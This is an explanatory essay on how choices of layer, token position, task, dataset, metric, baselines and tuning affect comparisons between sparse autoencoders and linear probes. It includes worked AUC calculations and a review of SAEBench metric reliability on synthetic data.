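# How the choice of layers, tasks and datasets affects comparisons of interpretability methods

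## What is compared, and what the evaluator has to choose

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network represents internally and how it uses those representations. Researchers disagree about which methods for doing this with language models are worth using, and much of the disagreement concerns the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which splits a model's internal state into many separate and ideally meaningful pieces. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs help with probing, which means reading some property of a text off the model's internal state, and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods. When Kantamneni and Engels summarised the work in a post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a reader objected that the study had examined the same layer of the model for every task, and that this was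 unfair to SAEs. The person who replied expected the layer to make little difference, but conceded that the choice "favours probes somewhat over SAEs".

To see what is at stake in that exchange, it helps to follow one sentence through a model: *She left her keys in the living room.*

### From a sentence to a score

A language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The example has about nine, counting the full stop. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers, each of which updates every vector. The vector at a particular layer and token is called an activation. Google's Gemma 3 1B model has 26 layers, so nine tokens give 234 activations, which a person can't interpret by reading the raw numbers. Layers also move information between tokens. In early layers, the activation at "room" mostly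 reflects that one word. In later layers, it can reflect the phrase "living room", and the activation at the full stop can carry information about the whole sentence.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the activation at the full stop carries the information that the sentence mentions a living room. She runs sentences with and without that phrase through the model, records the activations and trains a classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. The probe is usually a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A probe that can use every dimension of the activation is called a dense probe. A probe's success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

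The common score for a probe is the AUC (area under the curve). For a probe that detects mentions of a living room, the AUC is the chance that it gives a random sentence that mentions one a higher score than a random sentence that doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The researcher can compute the AUC without picking a cut-off between "yes" and "no".

A probe needs labelled examples of the thing it looks for. An SAE doesn't. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, give the basic design, which in slightly simplified notation is:

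z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the activation. The encoder (the first line) multiplies x by a matrix E, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero (the ReLU). The output z is much longer than x, and each of its entries is a latent. The decoder (the second line) rebuilds the activation as x̂, the sum of the columns of D, each scaled by the activity of its latent. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make the loss small. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that grows with the total activity of the latents and is weighted by λ. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active and usually makes the reconstruction worse. Researchers report the resulting sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active per token. Some newer designs drop the penalty and enforce sparsity directly, for example by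 keeping only a fixed number of the most active latents.

This loss uses no label for living rooms. Researchers hope that a latent for living rooms will appear anyway, because a dictionary of reusable concepts is an efficient way to reconstruct activations. Sometimes one does, as in an SAE with about 131,000 latents and an L0 of 114, where Kantamneni and colleagues found that latent 122774 is active on the phrase "living room". At the token "room" in the example, we would therefore expect roughly a hundred of the SAE's latents to be active, including 122774.

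A k-sparse probe combines the two tools. The researcher averages each latent's activity over the positive sentences and over the negative ones, keeps the k latents whose averages differ most, and trains a classifier on those alone. The value of k changes what the test measures. Karvonen and colleagues focus on k = 1, which tests whether a single latent matches the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues use k = 16 and k = 128, which allows for a concept that is spread over many latents.

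A dense probe should predict a concept better than a single latent, since it is trained on the labels and uses all the dimensions. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a dense probe on 256 dimensions predicts the model's errors in reconstructing a particle's direction with an AUC of 0.925, while no single SAE latent passes the paper's validation criteria for that task. The paper treats the probe as a tool for predicting a known concept as well as possible, and the SAE as a tool for isolating pieces that a person can name and test one at a time.

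Both tools can also change a model's behaviour, which is called steering. The simplest version adds a multiple of a vector v to the activation, x′ = x + αv, before the model continues its computation. The vector can come from a probe, and *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that researchers have used probe directions for intervention as well as for measurement. With an SAE, the researcher changes the latents from z to z′ and sets x′ = x + D(z′ − z). This formula starts from x rather than the SAE's reconstruction because, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, the reconstruction is never exact. Swapping it in would also delete whatever the SAE missed, so the measured effect would mix the intended edit with the effect of that deletion.

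### Eight choices

Anyone who compares interpretability methods has to choose a model, a layer, a token position, a task, a dataset, a metric, a set of baselines, and how much to tune each method.

The choice of model determines which representations there are to find, and that choice often depends on what is available. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which tests interpretability methods on models with planted quirks, restricts its SAE analysis to versions of Gemma 3 1B because ready-trained SAEs exist for only a few models. The choice can change the result. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a modification to SAEs and scores written descriptions of the latents by how accurately they predict when the latents are active. The modification raises this score from 0.551 to 0.732 on Pythia-1.4B but lowers it on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. A researcher with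 access to only one of these models could have confidently drawn a wrong general conclusion.

The layer determines how much processing the model has done on the text when the method is applied. Most studies use a layer near the middle, or the one that did best in a preliminary test. A new probe takes little computing, so changing layers is easier for probes than for SAEs, which normally have to be trained again for each layer. Some papers check whether their results hold at other layers. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), which proposes a new kind of SAE, gives its main results at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B and repeats the comparison at layers 9 and 27.

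The token position determines which of the nine activations at that layer the method gets. Kantamneni and colleagues use the last token because they reason that everything relevant has appeared by then. But a latent that is active at "room" may not still be active at the full stop. The alternative is to pool across tokens, for example by taking each latent's highest value in the sentence.

The task determines what counts as success, and the same information can help on one task and hurt on another. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the example of information about a text's language. One group of researchers used an SAE to remove this information from the text's representation, so that a search engine could match documents by meaning across languages. Another group used it to make a model answer in a chosen language by editing activations.

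Even for a fixed task, the dataset determines which examples represent the concept, and this can change whether a latent appears to detect it. On the English test sentences for the living-room task, latent 122774 had an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the AUC dropped to 0.64 because the latent isn't active on the French phrase for "living room".

The evaluator also has to choose a metric, and that choice can change the result. The modification in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that raised description scores so much on Pythia-1.4B changed average sparse-probing accuracy by less than one percentage point on every model. The description score also depends on which language models write and judge the descriptions. With those roles swapped, the score in the same Pythia comparison rose from 0.669 to 0.743, a much smaller gain.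 Two metrics can even support opposite conclusions. The abstract of *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that features typically respond to only one concept, which suggests clean separation, but that steering one feature often affects many concepts.

A baseline is the simpler method that a new method has to beat, so "better" means better than that baseline. Lamsiyah and colleagues ask that the new method and the baseline get matched information. If an SAE probe pools all nine tokens of a sentence and the dense probe uses only the full stop, the SAE probe may do better because it has the other eight tokens.

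Tuning effort is the least visible of the eight. The method whose settings are tuned more will tend to look better. The usual safeguard is nested selection, which means choosing the layer and settings on validation data and reporting the score on separate test data. Kantamneni and Engels write in their post that they first thought SAEs were winning on some noisy datasets, when they were taking the best test score. Once they picked the method on validation data, they could no longer reliably tell in advance which one would win, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably due to chance.

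### What an evaluation can ask

Which choices are reasonable depends on the evaluator's goal. She may want a method to recover what the model represents, only to help with a practical task, or to find something nobody was looking for. People who argue about SAEs often have different goals in mind.

Recovery is the hardest to test, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses. Researchers rely on reconstruction error and sparsity instead, but Karvonen and colleagues use an extreme case to show that these are not enough. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could have a separate latent for every activation, including one for the word "room" in one particular sentence. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1, but explain nothing. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) makes the more general point that if the wrong latents are active, the interpretation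 is wrong, however good the reconstruction.

Successful steering doesn't prove that the model normally uses a direction either. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample in which a steering direction has two parts. The first correlates with the concept but has no connection to the model's output, while the second affects the output but is normally inactive. Editing along the combined direction carries the signal from the first part to the second and changes the answer through a route the model wasn't using before. Conversely, if a model has two redundant pathways, a researcher can delete a feature it does use and see no change.

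Most of this doesn't matter for the practical question. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, tried to detect harmful intent in user prompts that differed in kind from the training examples. SAEs did worse than linear probes, and the team moved its effort away from fundamental SAE research. That result is close to decisive for someone building a detector. It is weaker evidence about recovery, because even a perfect SAE might do worse than a probe on such a test, as the reader who raised the layer objection also argued.

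Discovery is different again, because a probe can only find what somebody has thought to label. Suppose that most of the living-room sentences in a dataset came from property listings. A dense probe might score well by detecting estate agents' writing style, and its AUC would not reveal this. A researcher browsing the most active SAE latents might notice one for property listings and realise what the probe had learned. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both the probing study and the DeepMind work, says in the fireside chat *White-box Methods for AI Control* that SAEs are apparently the state of the art at generating hypotheses about some social-science datasets, though he also complains that they lose to "dumb baselines like linear probes". A commenter under the Kantamneni and Engels post accepts that for someone who wants SAEs only for unsupervised discovery, the probing results "are not very important".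 But discovery is hard to score, because there are no labels to check unexpected findings against.

### Real applications and proxies

The problem of matching tests to claims is older than SAEs. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations into three types, from closest to real use to furthest from it. An application-grounded evaluation tests the method with its intended users doing their actual work. For example, it might compare doctors who make diagnoses with the help of a model's explanations to doctors who have explanations written by other people. In a human-grounded evaluation, ordinary people do a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation of it. A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human subjects and uses a formal quantity, such as sparsity, as a proxy for explanation quality.

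*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still recommends tests in which people predict a model's behaviour, identify the cause of an error or propose a fix, but it warns that such studies are usually expensive. Proxies dominate in large part because of this cost. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted proxies, but thought them most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model in question, and possibly also while a method is immature. They mainly recommended that the claim a study makes should match the type of evaluation it uses.

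Reconstruction error and L0 are clearly functional proxies, and the warning applies to them. Karvonen and colleagues found that gains on such measures do not reliably improve practical performance. Probing is harder to classify. A company might use a probe to flag harmful prompts automatically, with nobody reading an explanation. Testing that probe on real prompts needs no human subjects, yet it is very close to the application. Kantamneni and colleagues used a collection of 113 classification datasets, which is further from the application. They defend probing as a more effective measure of usefulness than reconstruction error, but accept that it is "ultimately still a proxy metric".

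## Why a layer or task can favour one method

Demian Till, the reader who objected to the single layer, argued that a model may represent a concept with a few latents at one layer and with many at another. If the evaluator tests the layer where the concept is spread over many latents, a k-sparse probe loses most of the information, because it can use only k of them. A dense probe loses much less because it can add up many features that each correlate weakly with the concept, and some of the baselines in the study could also combine them non-linearly.

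Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B because the baselines did best there, which strengthens the worry that the layer favoured the baselines. The reply under *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* gave no reason for expecting the layer to make little difference. One possible reason is that a layer adds an update to each vector instead of replacing it, so a direction that carries a concept at layer 15 will often still carry it at layer 20. The choice of layer could still matter when the concept scatters.

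### One latent or a hundred

Suppose m latents carry information about a concept. On sentences without the concept, each latent varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1. On sentences with the concept, its average is higher by d and its standard deviation is unchanged. Suppose also that the latents vary independently and follow bell curves, that the SAE loses no information, and that there is enough data to find the best weights for each probe. Real latents don't follow bell curves (most of them are at exactly zero on most tokens), so the numbers below illustrate the mechanism but don't predict any particular score.

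A dense probe can add up all m latents. The gap between the two groups of sentences then grows to md. The random variation grows only to √m, because independent errors partly cancel. Measured in standard deviations, the separation is therefore

s = md / √m = d√m

A k-sparse probe adds up only k of the latents, so its separation is d√k, as long as k is no larger than m.

To turn a separation into an AUC, draw one random sentence with the concept and one without. The difference between their scores is s on average, with a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The chance that the difference is positive is

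AUC = Φ(s / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

With m = 100 and d = 0.3, the dense probe has a separation of 3 and an AUC of 0.98. The k = 16 probe has a separation of 1.2 and an AUC of 0.80. The k = 1 probe has an AUC of 0.58, barely better than guessing. If the model represents the concept in one latent with a separation of 3, all three probes have an AUC of 0.98. The table also includes two more cases and the other value of k that Kantamneni and colleagues used.

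| Where the concept sits | Dense | k = 128 | k = 16 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 latent, d = 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 16 latents, d = 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 100 latents, d = 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 latents, d = 0.095 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

The dense score is the same in every row, so a researcher who picks a layer by that score can't tell these situations apart, and she might choose the wrong layer because of a tiny difference. Suppose the concept sits in one latent at layer A, with a separation of 3, and in a hundred latents at layer B, with a total separation of 3.2. The dense probe has an AUC of 0.983 at A and 0.988 at B, so she picks B. That choice raises the dense probe's AUC by 0.005 but lowers the k = 16 probe's by about 0.17.

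There are two reasons to think the usual effect is smaller. One is that the study also used k = 128, and a concept has to spread over more than 128 latents before that limit costs anything. The other is that latents are unlikely to vary independently. If every pair of the hundred latents has a correlation of 0.1, part of the noise is common to all of them and doesn't cancel, however many the probe adds up. The separation becomes

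s = d√m / √(1 + (m − 1) × 0.1)

for the dense probe, with k in place of m for the sparse one. The AUCs are then 0.74 for the dense probe and 0.70 for k = 16, so a gap of 18 hundredths shrinks to about 4. (A dense probe might win some of this back by using other dimensions to estimate the common noise and subtract it.) On these numbers, the reply's guess that the layer would make little difference looks reasonable, but so does Till's worry, and only measurements at several layers can decide between them.

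The same arithmetic applies when the layer stays fixed and the task changes. For each of their datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the best single latent among 128 candidates. The best latent had an AUC of 0.989 for recognising Italy as the country in question, but only 0.782 for recognising headlines from the Obama administration. The latter latent was active on strings of numbers, which have no obvious connection to Obama. In the terms of the worked example, those AUCs are separations of about 3.2 and 1.1. A dense probe could hardly improve on the best latent in a benchmark full of tasks like the first, but it could improve much more on tasks like the second because it can combine many weak clues. The study's SAE probes also did better on average with a larger k, as we would expect if many of its concepts spread over more than a handful of latents at layer 20. That supports part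 of Till's explanation, although it doesn't show that another layer would have held the same concepts more compactly.

### How scarce data changes the odds

So far the researcher has had plenty of data. When she has little, the dense probe is at a disadvantage because it has to learn a weight for every dimension of the activation. With 2,000 dimensions and 20 example sentences, infinitely many combinations of weights separate the training examples perfectly, and most of them rely on coincidental features of those sentences.

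The cost is easiest to calculate for a very simple dense probe, which subtracts the average negative activation from the average positive one and uses the result as its weights. With n examples per class, each weight contains an error with a variance of 2/n. If the activation has p dimensions with independent noise, and the best possible separation is s, the probe achieves a separation of roughly

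s² / √(s² + 2p/n)

For s = 3 and p = 2,000, the AUC is 0.94 with 500 examples per class and only 0.62 with 10.

Suppose the k = 1 probe gets the same 10 examples per class, and one latent out of 16,000 carries the concept with a separation of 3. The probe picks the latent whose class averages differ most. The largest chance difference among the irrelevant latents is usually a little under 2, so the probe nearly always picks the right latent and keeps its AUC of 0.98.

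This advantage disappears if the concept is scattered. When a hundred latents each differ by 0.3, thousands of irrelevant latents will show larger differences by chance, and the probe will mostly select those. Scarce data helps a sparse probe when the concept is concentrated in a few latents. The choice of layer therefore matters more to the study than Till's comment suggests. If a concept is scattered at layer 20 but concentrated at another layer, testing at layer 20 with few examples removes the condition under which an SAE should do best.

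Real dense probes also do better than the crude one in this calculation. Logistic regression normally includes a penalty on large weights, which limits how closely the probe fits chance patterns in the training data. PCA regression, another of the study's baselines, first reduces the activations to the directions along which they vary most, keeping at most 100. If the concept lies along those directions, the baseline has far fewer weights to learn, and a small sample reduces its accuracy much less.

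Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions that would favour SAEs in this way. They expected SAE probes to lose when data was abundant and balanced, because an SAE discards some of the activation. They hoped that when examples were few, positives were rare, labels were wrong or the test set had changed, the benefit of starting from meaningful latents would outweigh that loss. Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, argues that recent evaluations may underestimate SAEs because they mostly used well-defined tasks with good labels and little change between training and test data. It includes the probing study among those evaluations, but the description fits that study badly, because Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half of the training labels in one experiment and tested on eight datasets with deliberately altered text in another.

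### The opposite error: searching too hard

As a remedy, Till proposed letting every method compete at a range of layers. The study's existing "quiver of arrows" procedure could accommodate this. It starts with a set of baseline methods, picks the one with the best validation AUC on each dataset, and records its test AUC. It then repeats the process with SAE probes added to the set. The change in test AUC measures what SAEs add to a practitioner's toolkit. Till wanted the quiver to contain each method at each of several layers.

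This works only if the researcher uses validation data to choose the layer. Suppose she instead runs her method at all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and reports the best test score. Suppose also that every layer has a true AUC of 0.80, and that each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of 42 such errors is on average about 2.2 standard deviations above zero, so she will report an AUC of about 0.82, which is 0.02 too high purely by chance.

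A standard approximation gives an error of about 0.01 for an AUC of 0.80 on 1,945 balanced examples, the average size of the study's test sets. The smallest test sets have 100 examples, which raises the error to about 0.045 and would make the best of 42 layers look about 0.1 better than it is. The inflation should be lower in practice, because the layers share the same test sentences and neighbouring layers tend to make similar mistakes.

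Picking the best layer separately for each dataset tends to inflate the average score, however many datasets are used, because each choice favours errors that raise the score. Picking one setting for all the datasets together is much safer. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge "a slight leakage of test data" in their choice of SAEs and values of k, but they relied on trends across many datasets. If each of 113 scores has an independent error of 0.01, the error of their average is about 0.001, so choosing the setting with the best average can inflate the result very little. Any leakage would also have favoured the SAEs.

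Nested selection protects against this by choosing the winner on validation data and scoring it on a separate test set. Luck may have raised the winner's validation score, but that luck doesn't carry over to the test set. When there were more than 128 examples, the study set aside a fifth of the training data for validation. With fewer, it mostly used cross-validation, which repeats the split several times with different examples held out for validation.

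Nested selection keeps the choice of layer from inflating the reported score, but it can't guarantee a good choice. A fifth of 1,024 training examples is about 205, and an AUC of 0.80 measured on those has an error of about 0.03. If the best layer beats the others by less than that, the choice between them is partly chance, and every candidate added to the quiver increases the risk of a wrong choice. Kantamneni and colleagues raise this problem with their own design, since including several SAE probes makes it more likely that one does well on validation data by chance and then does worse on the test data. Till's larger quiver would be fairer about layers but would increase this risk. A reasonable compromise would be to try each method at three or four well-spaced layers.

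Both methods also need a similar search budget. If a researcher searches 42 layers for the SAE but only one for the dense probe, and reports the best test scores, the SAE gains 0.02 from selection alone. Trying three dictionary sizes and two values of k at each layer brings the total to 252 candidates and raises this advantage to almost 0.03. Nested selection removes the advantage, but the method with more candidates still has more chances to find a configuration that suits the task. The study's search budgets were fairly even, with ten settings for each of five baseline methods and about ten for each of six kinds of SAE probe. These counts exclude the effort of training the SAEs, which is harder to equalise.

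Interpretability researchers inherited this problem from neuroscientists, who trained linear classifiers on brain recordings before anyone used them on language models. Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call it "double dipping", which means using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it. A brain scan contains thousands of small volumes. If a researcher picked the ones that responded most to pictures of faces and then used the same scans to report how strongly they respond, she would find a response even if the scans contained only noise. The same thing happens with an SAE if she picks the latents that best separate two groups of sentences and then reports how well they separate those sentences.

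### Why a perfect dictionary might lose

Till's objection to the single layer was part of a broader argument that even an ideal SAE might not do well in the probing study. Such an SAE would find every feature the model represents at a layer, in its most basic form. Each decoder column would point exactly along its feature's direction, the reconstruction would be perfect, and every latent would have a clear meaning. With one of these SAEs for each component of a model, researchers could trace how the features produce one another and so basically understand the model.

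Till's first reason was that every task was tested at the same layer. He also thought that the model might not represent some concepts along a single direction at any layer. His example was deciding whether the second half of a prompt follows logically from the first. People wrote the labels for this task, and a model reading the prompt may not work out the answer unless asked. He added that this might be a bad example. But if the model has no such direction, the ideal SAE has no latent for the concept, while a dense probe can still get a decent score from clues such as repeated words.

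Finally, a concept that people find simple may consist of many features. One of the study's tasks is to recognise front-page headlines. A model might have separate features for wars, elections, disasters and famous people, all of which make the front page more likely, but no feature for front pages as such. If an SAE splits a broad "important news" latent into fifty precise ones, it may describe the model more faithfully but could score worse, because a k = 16 probe can no longer use all the relevant information.

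How far this argument reaches depends on the limit on k. A perfect SAE satisfies x = Dz + c, so for any dense linear probe with weights w,

w·x = (Dᵀw)·z + w·c

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the latents, so with enough data and no limit on k, a perfect SAE can match every dense linear probe, whatever the concept. It can do worse than a baseline only if k is too small, there is too little data to find the right weights, or the baseline uses non-linear combinations. The last reason seems to matter least, since Kantamneni and colleagues found that logistic regression, which is linear, was most often the best baseline at layer 20. They also mention work by Gallifant and others in which probes on all of an SAE's latents beat the baselines, although those probes could use every token of the text and the baselines could use only one.

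The ideal SAE might also do better if the task were steering. *The best vector for probing is not the best vector for steering* makes the general claim in its title, and a participant in the discussion of the post suggests that the best direction for reading a feature is perpendicular to all the other features. Suppose that a model represents living rooms along v = (1, 0) and furniture along u = (0.6, 0.8). To detect living rooms however much furniture the text mentions, a probe needs a direction perpendicular to u, such as w = (1, −0.75). But w ≈ 1.56v − 0.94u, so steering with w pushes the model towards living rooms and away from furniture. The ideal SAE's decoder supplies v, which changes only the intended feature. The dense probe could therefore be better for detection but worse for steering.

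Kantamneni and colleagues accept much of the argument. They write that even the model's true features might give only a mild advantage over ordinary linear probes. If an SAE loses in their test, it could therefore be because the SAE missed the model's concepts or because the model doesn't use the concepts that people chose. These explanations are hard to separate, as with the "living room" latent that failed on French text. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version. The SAE may have failed to find a general living-room feature, or the model may have no such feature at that layer.

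The reply to Till accepted that an SAE might capture the model's own set of concepts and miss "the things we want", and said that the results fit this view. But it called this bad news because it makes SAEs substantially less useful for practical tasks. Till had already conceded that anyone planning to use SAEs for probing with scarce data should take the results seriously. The reply is right about detection, but it leaves open whether some other practical task needs the model's own concepts. It included a request for evidence on this question, in the form of tasks that become possible once researchers can trace a model's features.

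Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position* (2026), draw a rule from the disagreement that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. An earlier version, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025), separates the two cases by whether the researcher supplies the concept or hopes to get it as an output. The rule fits the probing results well, but Peng, Movva and colleagues devised it after seeing them, and sorting past results is easier than predicting new ones. The rule also doesn't help determine whether a particular SAE has found the model's real features. For that, Kantamneni and colleagues suggest probing small models, such as ones trained on board games, where the experimenter knows the true features.

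## What synthetic data and random baselines show about the standard benchmark

An experimenter who knows the true features can use them to check both an SAE and whether the usual tests of SAEs give the right answer. The most common set of tests is SAEBench, and people who propose a new kind of SAE often use its scores to argue that their design is better. If the scores are noisy or measure something other than quality, the field may be choosing the wrong designs.

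### Eight metrics, with one layer per model

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs for the benchmark. They used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and layer 8 of the much smaller Pythia-160M. The benchmark scores each SAE on eight metrics.

| Metric | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replaces activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token |
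| Automated interpretability | Has a language model describe a latent, then checks whether the description predicts when the latent is active |
| Sparse probing | Trains a k-sparse probe on labelled concepts, such as professions |
| Feature absorption | Checks whether a general latent stays silent on cases that a more specific latent covers |
| RAVEL | Edits latents to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that related facts stay the same |
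| Unlearning | Suppresses latents linked to dangerous biology and checks that other knowledge survives |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Deletes latents for an irrelevant attribute that a probe has learned to use |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Deletes latents for one class and checks that probes for the other classes still work |

Absorption can happen when an SAE has, for example, one latent for rooms and another for living rooms. Both should be active on "living room", but the SAE can lower its L0 by activating only the specific one. The general latent then comes to mean "rooms except living rooms", which will mislead anyone who relies on it. The Matryoshka SAE is designed to prevent this by nesting its dictionary. The first few thousand latents have to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group that includes them, and finally the whole dictionary. This pushes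 the first group to keep general concepts.

On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse at reconstruction than the best designs. But at commonly used L0 values, they did best on most of the metrics for separating concepts, and they led by 30 to 40% on SCR and absorption. A researcher who compared only reconstruction would have chosen a different design.

The advantage on SCR also depended on the model, and did not appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think that the smaller model represents professions and demographic attributes too weakly for the test to work. If so, the SCR score partly measures the language model, because an SAE can't separate two concepts well if the model barely represents them.

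How SAEs are trained can also reverse a result. In the first release of SAEBench, the ReLU SAE, the oldest design, seemed to have less absorption than other designs. Karvonen and colleagues then trained it with a newer method and found that it had the most absorption of all. They believe the earlier result came from many latents that were never active.

Some metrics don't work at every layer. The original absorption test deleted a latent and measured the effect on a spelling task. In later layers this effect drops to zero, because the model has already moved the information to the final token. SAEBench instead measures each latent's contribution at the layer itself, so the test works throughout the model. The trained SAEs still come from one layer per model, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other layers might behave differently.

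Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is still the usual place to test. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) both use it for most of their work on real models. Using the same layer makes papers easier to compare, but any peculiarity of that layer could affect all of their results.

### Whether a score repeats

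Chanin co-authored SAEBench and worked with Till on its absorption metric. His audit covers five of the eight metrics, plus a newer version of sparse probing that uses the probing study's 113 datasets. He found this newer version to be the most reliable.

His simplest check was to run each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The SAE doesn't change between runs, so any difference in the score is noise. If a single score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of s√2. An s estimated from only five runs is itself uncertain, so Chanin multiplies by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96. To be reasonably confident that one SAE is better than another after one run each, a researcher needs a gap of about

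2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For the original version of sparse probing at k = 1, s is 0.009 and the necessary gap is 0.035. For the newer version it is 0.004. The problem is much worse for TPP. At its usual setting, which deletes ten latents, the average score was 0.025 and s was 0.010, so the necessary gap is larger than the average score.

Chanin then trained four SAEs of clearly different kinds and scored them repeatedly during training. Most metrics improved, as hoped. But TPP scores fell for all four SAEs when the test deleted 50 or more latents. SCR scores fell for two of the four, even at the usual setting of ten latents. Both were BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the most active latents across a batch of tokens.

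Chanin treats a falling score as a clear sign that the metric is wrong. This assumes that training improves what the metric is meant to measure, which is plausible but not certain, because training for sparsity also encourages absorption. An SAE could in principle get better at reconstruction while getting worse at separating concepts.

The test closest to what designers do compared four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three training runs of each. Only seven of 34 scores could reliably distinguish the versions. Four of those seven were reconstruction measures, two came from the newer probing test and one came from RAVEL. The metrics' rankings of these similar versions also barely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four very different SAEs. SAEBench can therefore detect a large improvement, but a researcher who uses it to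 tune a setting will often be choosing by chance.

### Scores against known features

A score can be perfectly reproducible and still measure the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin used SynthSAEBench-16k, a synthetic model that he had built with Adrià Garriga-Alonso to stand in for a language model. It has 16,384 features, each with a known random direction. It produces an activation by picking which features are active and adding up their directions, scaled by how strongly each is active.

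About two thirds of the features form hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is, just as something can be a living room only if it is a room. Some features are also far more common than others. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, using five designs at seven sparsity levels each. Each SAE had only 4,096 latents, too few to learn every feature, so he assumed it would learn roughly the 4,096 most common ones. The table below labels these features "within reach".

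Since the true directions are known, he could match each decoder column to a true feature and average the cosine similarities of the pairs, which is one reasonable definition of an SAE's true quality. He then built synthetic versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP, and used rank correlation to check whether each test ordered the 35 SAEs by true quality. A correlation of 1 means the order matched exactly, 0 means there was no relation, and a negative value means better SAEs tended to score worse.

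| Test | Fewest latents | Middle | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Probing with k = 1, 4 or 16* | | | |
| One feature within reach | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Combination of two or three features within reach | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| One feature out of reach | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| *Deleting 10, 100 or 500 latents* | | | |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, features within reach | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
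| TPP, features out of reach | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

When a single-latent probe tests for a feature that the SAE could have learned, its accuracy correlates fairly well with the SAE's true quality (0.70, first column). When the SAE could not have learned the feature, the correlation is 0.01. In that case the score depends on whichever latent happens to correlate with the missing feature, which has little to do with the SAE's quality.

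This finding matters for the choice of task because nobody knows which concepts an SAE can capture in a real language model. A benchmark's average therefore mixes tasks that measure quality with tasks that mostly add noise, in unknown proportions. The finding also gives some support to Till's argument that an SAE can do badly on a human concept without being a bad SAE.

The right value of k also depends on the task. For a single feature, k = 16 makes the test too easy. Almost every SAE has an accuracy above 0.99, although their true quality ranges from 0.56 to 0.79, so the accuracies are too close together to rank the SAEs well. For concepts that combine several features, k = 16 gives the best ranking of all. Chanin's example is "is the letter L", which a model might represent as one feature for the capital and another for the lowercase letter.

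The clean split between 0.70 and 0.01 did not always hold when Chanin repeated the test on altered versions of the synthetic model. With k = 16, the correlation for features out of reach rose from 0.23 to 0.73 when all features were active more often, and to 0.67 when the strength of their activity varied more. These figures are rough because he used only nine SAEs for each version. He suggests that when the missing features are common enough, a probe can detect them through latents for related features.

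### Why the two deletion tests fail

A more basic problem with SCR is that, at the usual setting, it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin included this dictionary in the comparison, and its latents were exactly the first 4,096 true features.

One way that this can happen follows from the procedure. SCR starts with a probe that has learned to rely on the wrong attribute. Suppose a probe for professors is trained only on male professors and female nurses, and ends up with the rule

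score = 0.9 × professor + 1.1 × male − 1

where each attribute is 1 if present and 0 if not, and a positive score means "professor". On a balanced test set the probe gets male professors and female nurses right, but it gets female professors (−0.1) and male nurses (+0.1) wrong. Its accuracy is 50%.

A perfect dictionary has a latent for "male", and deleting it removes that term completely. Every professor then scores 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the probe never predicts "professor" and its accuracy is still 50%. A worse SAE might remove only half of the "male" term. Male professors then score 0.45, male nurses score −0.45, and only female professors are still misclassified, so accuracy rises to 75%. The worse SAE gets the better SCR score because the probe's cut-off was set for scores that included the "male" term and isn't adjusted after the deletion.

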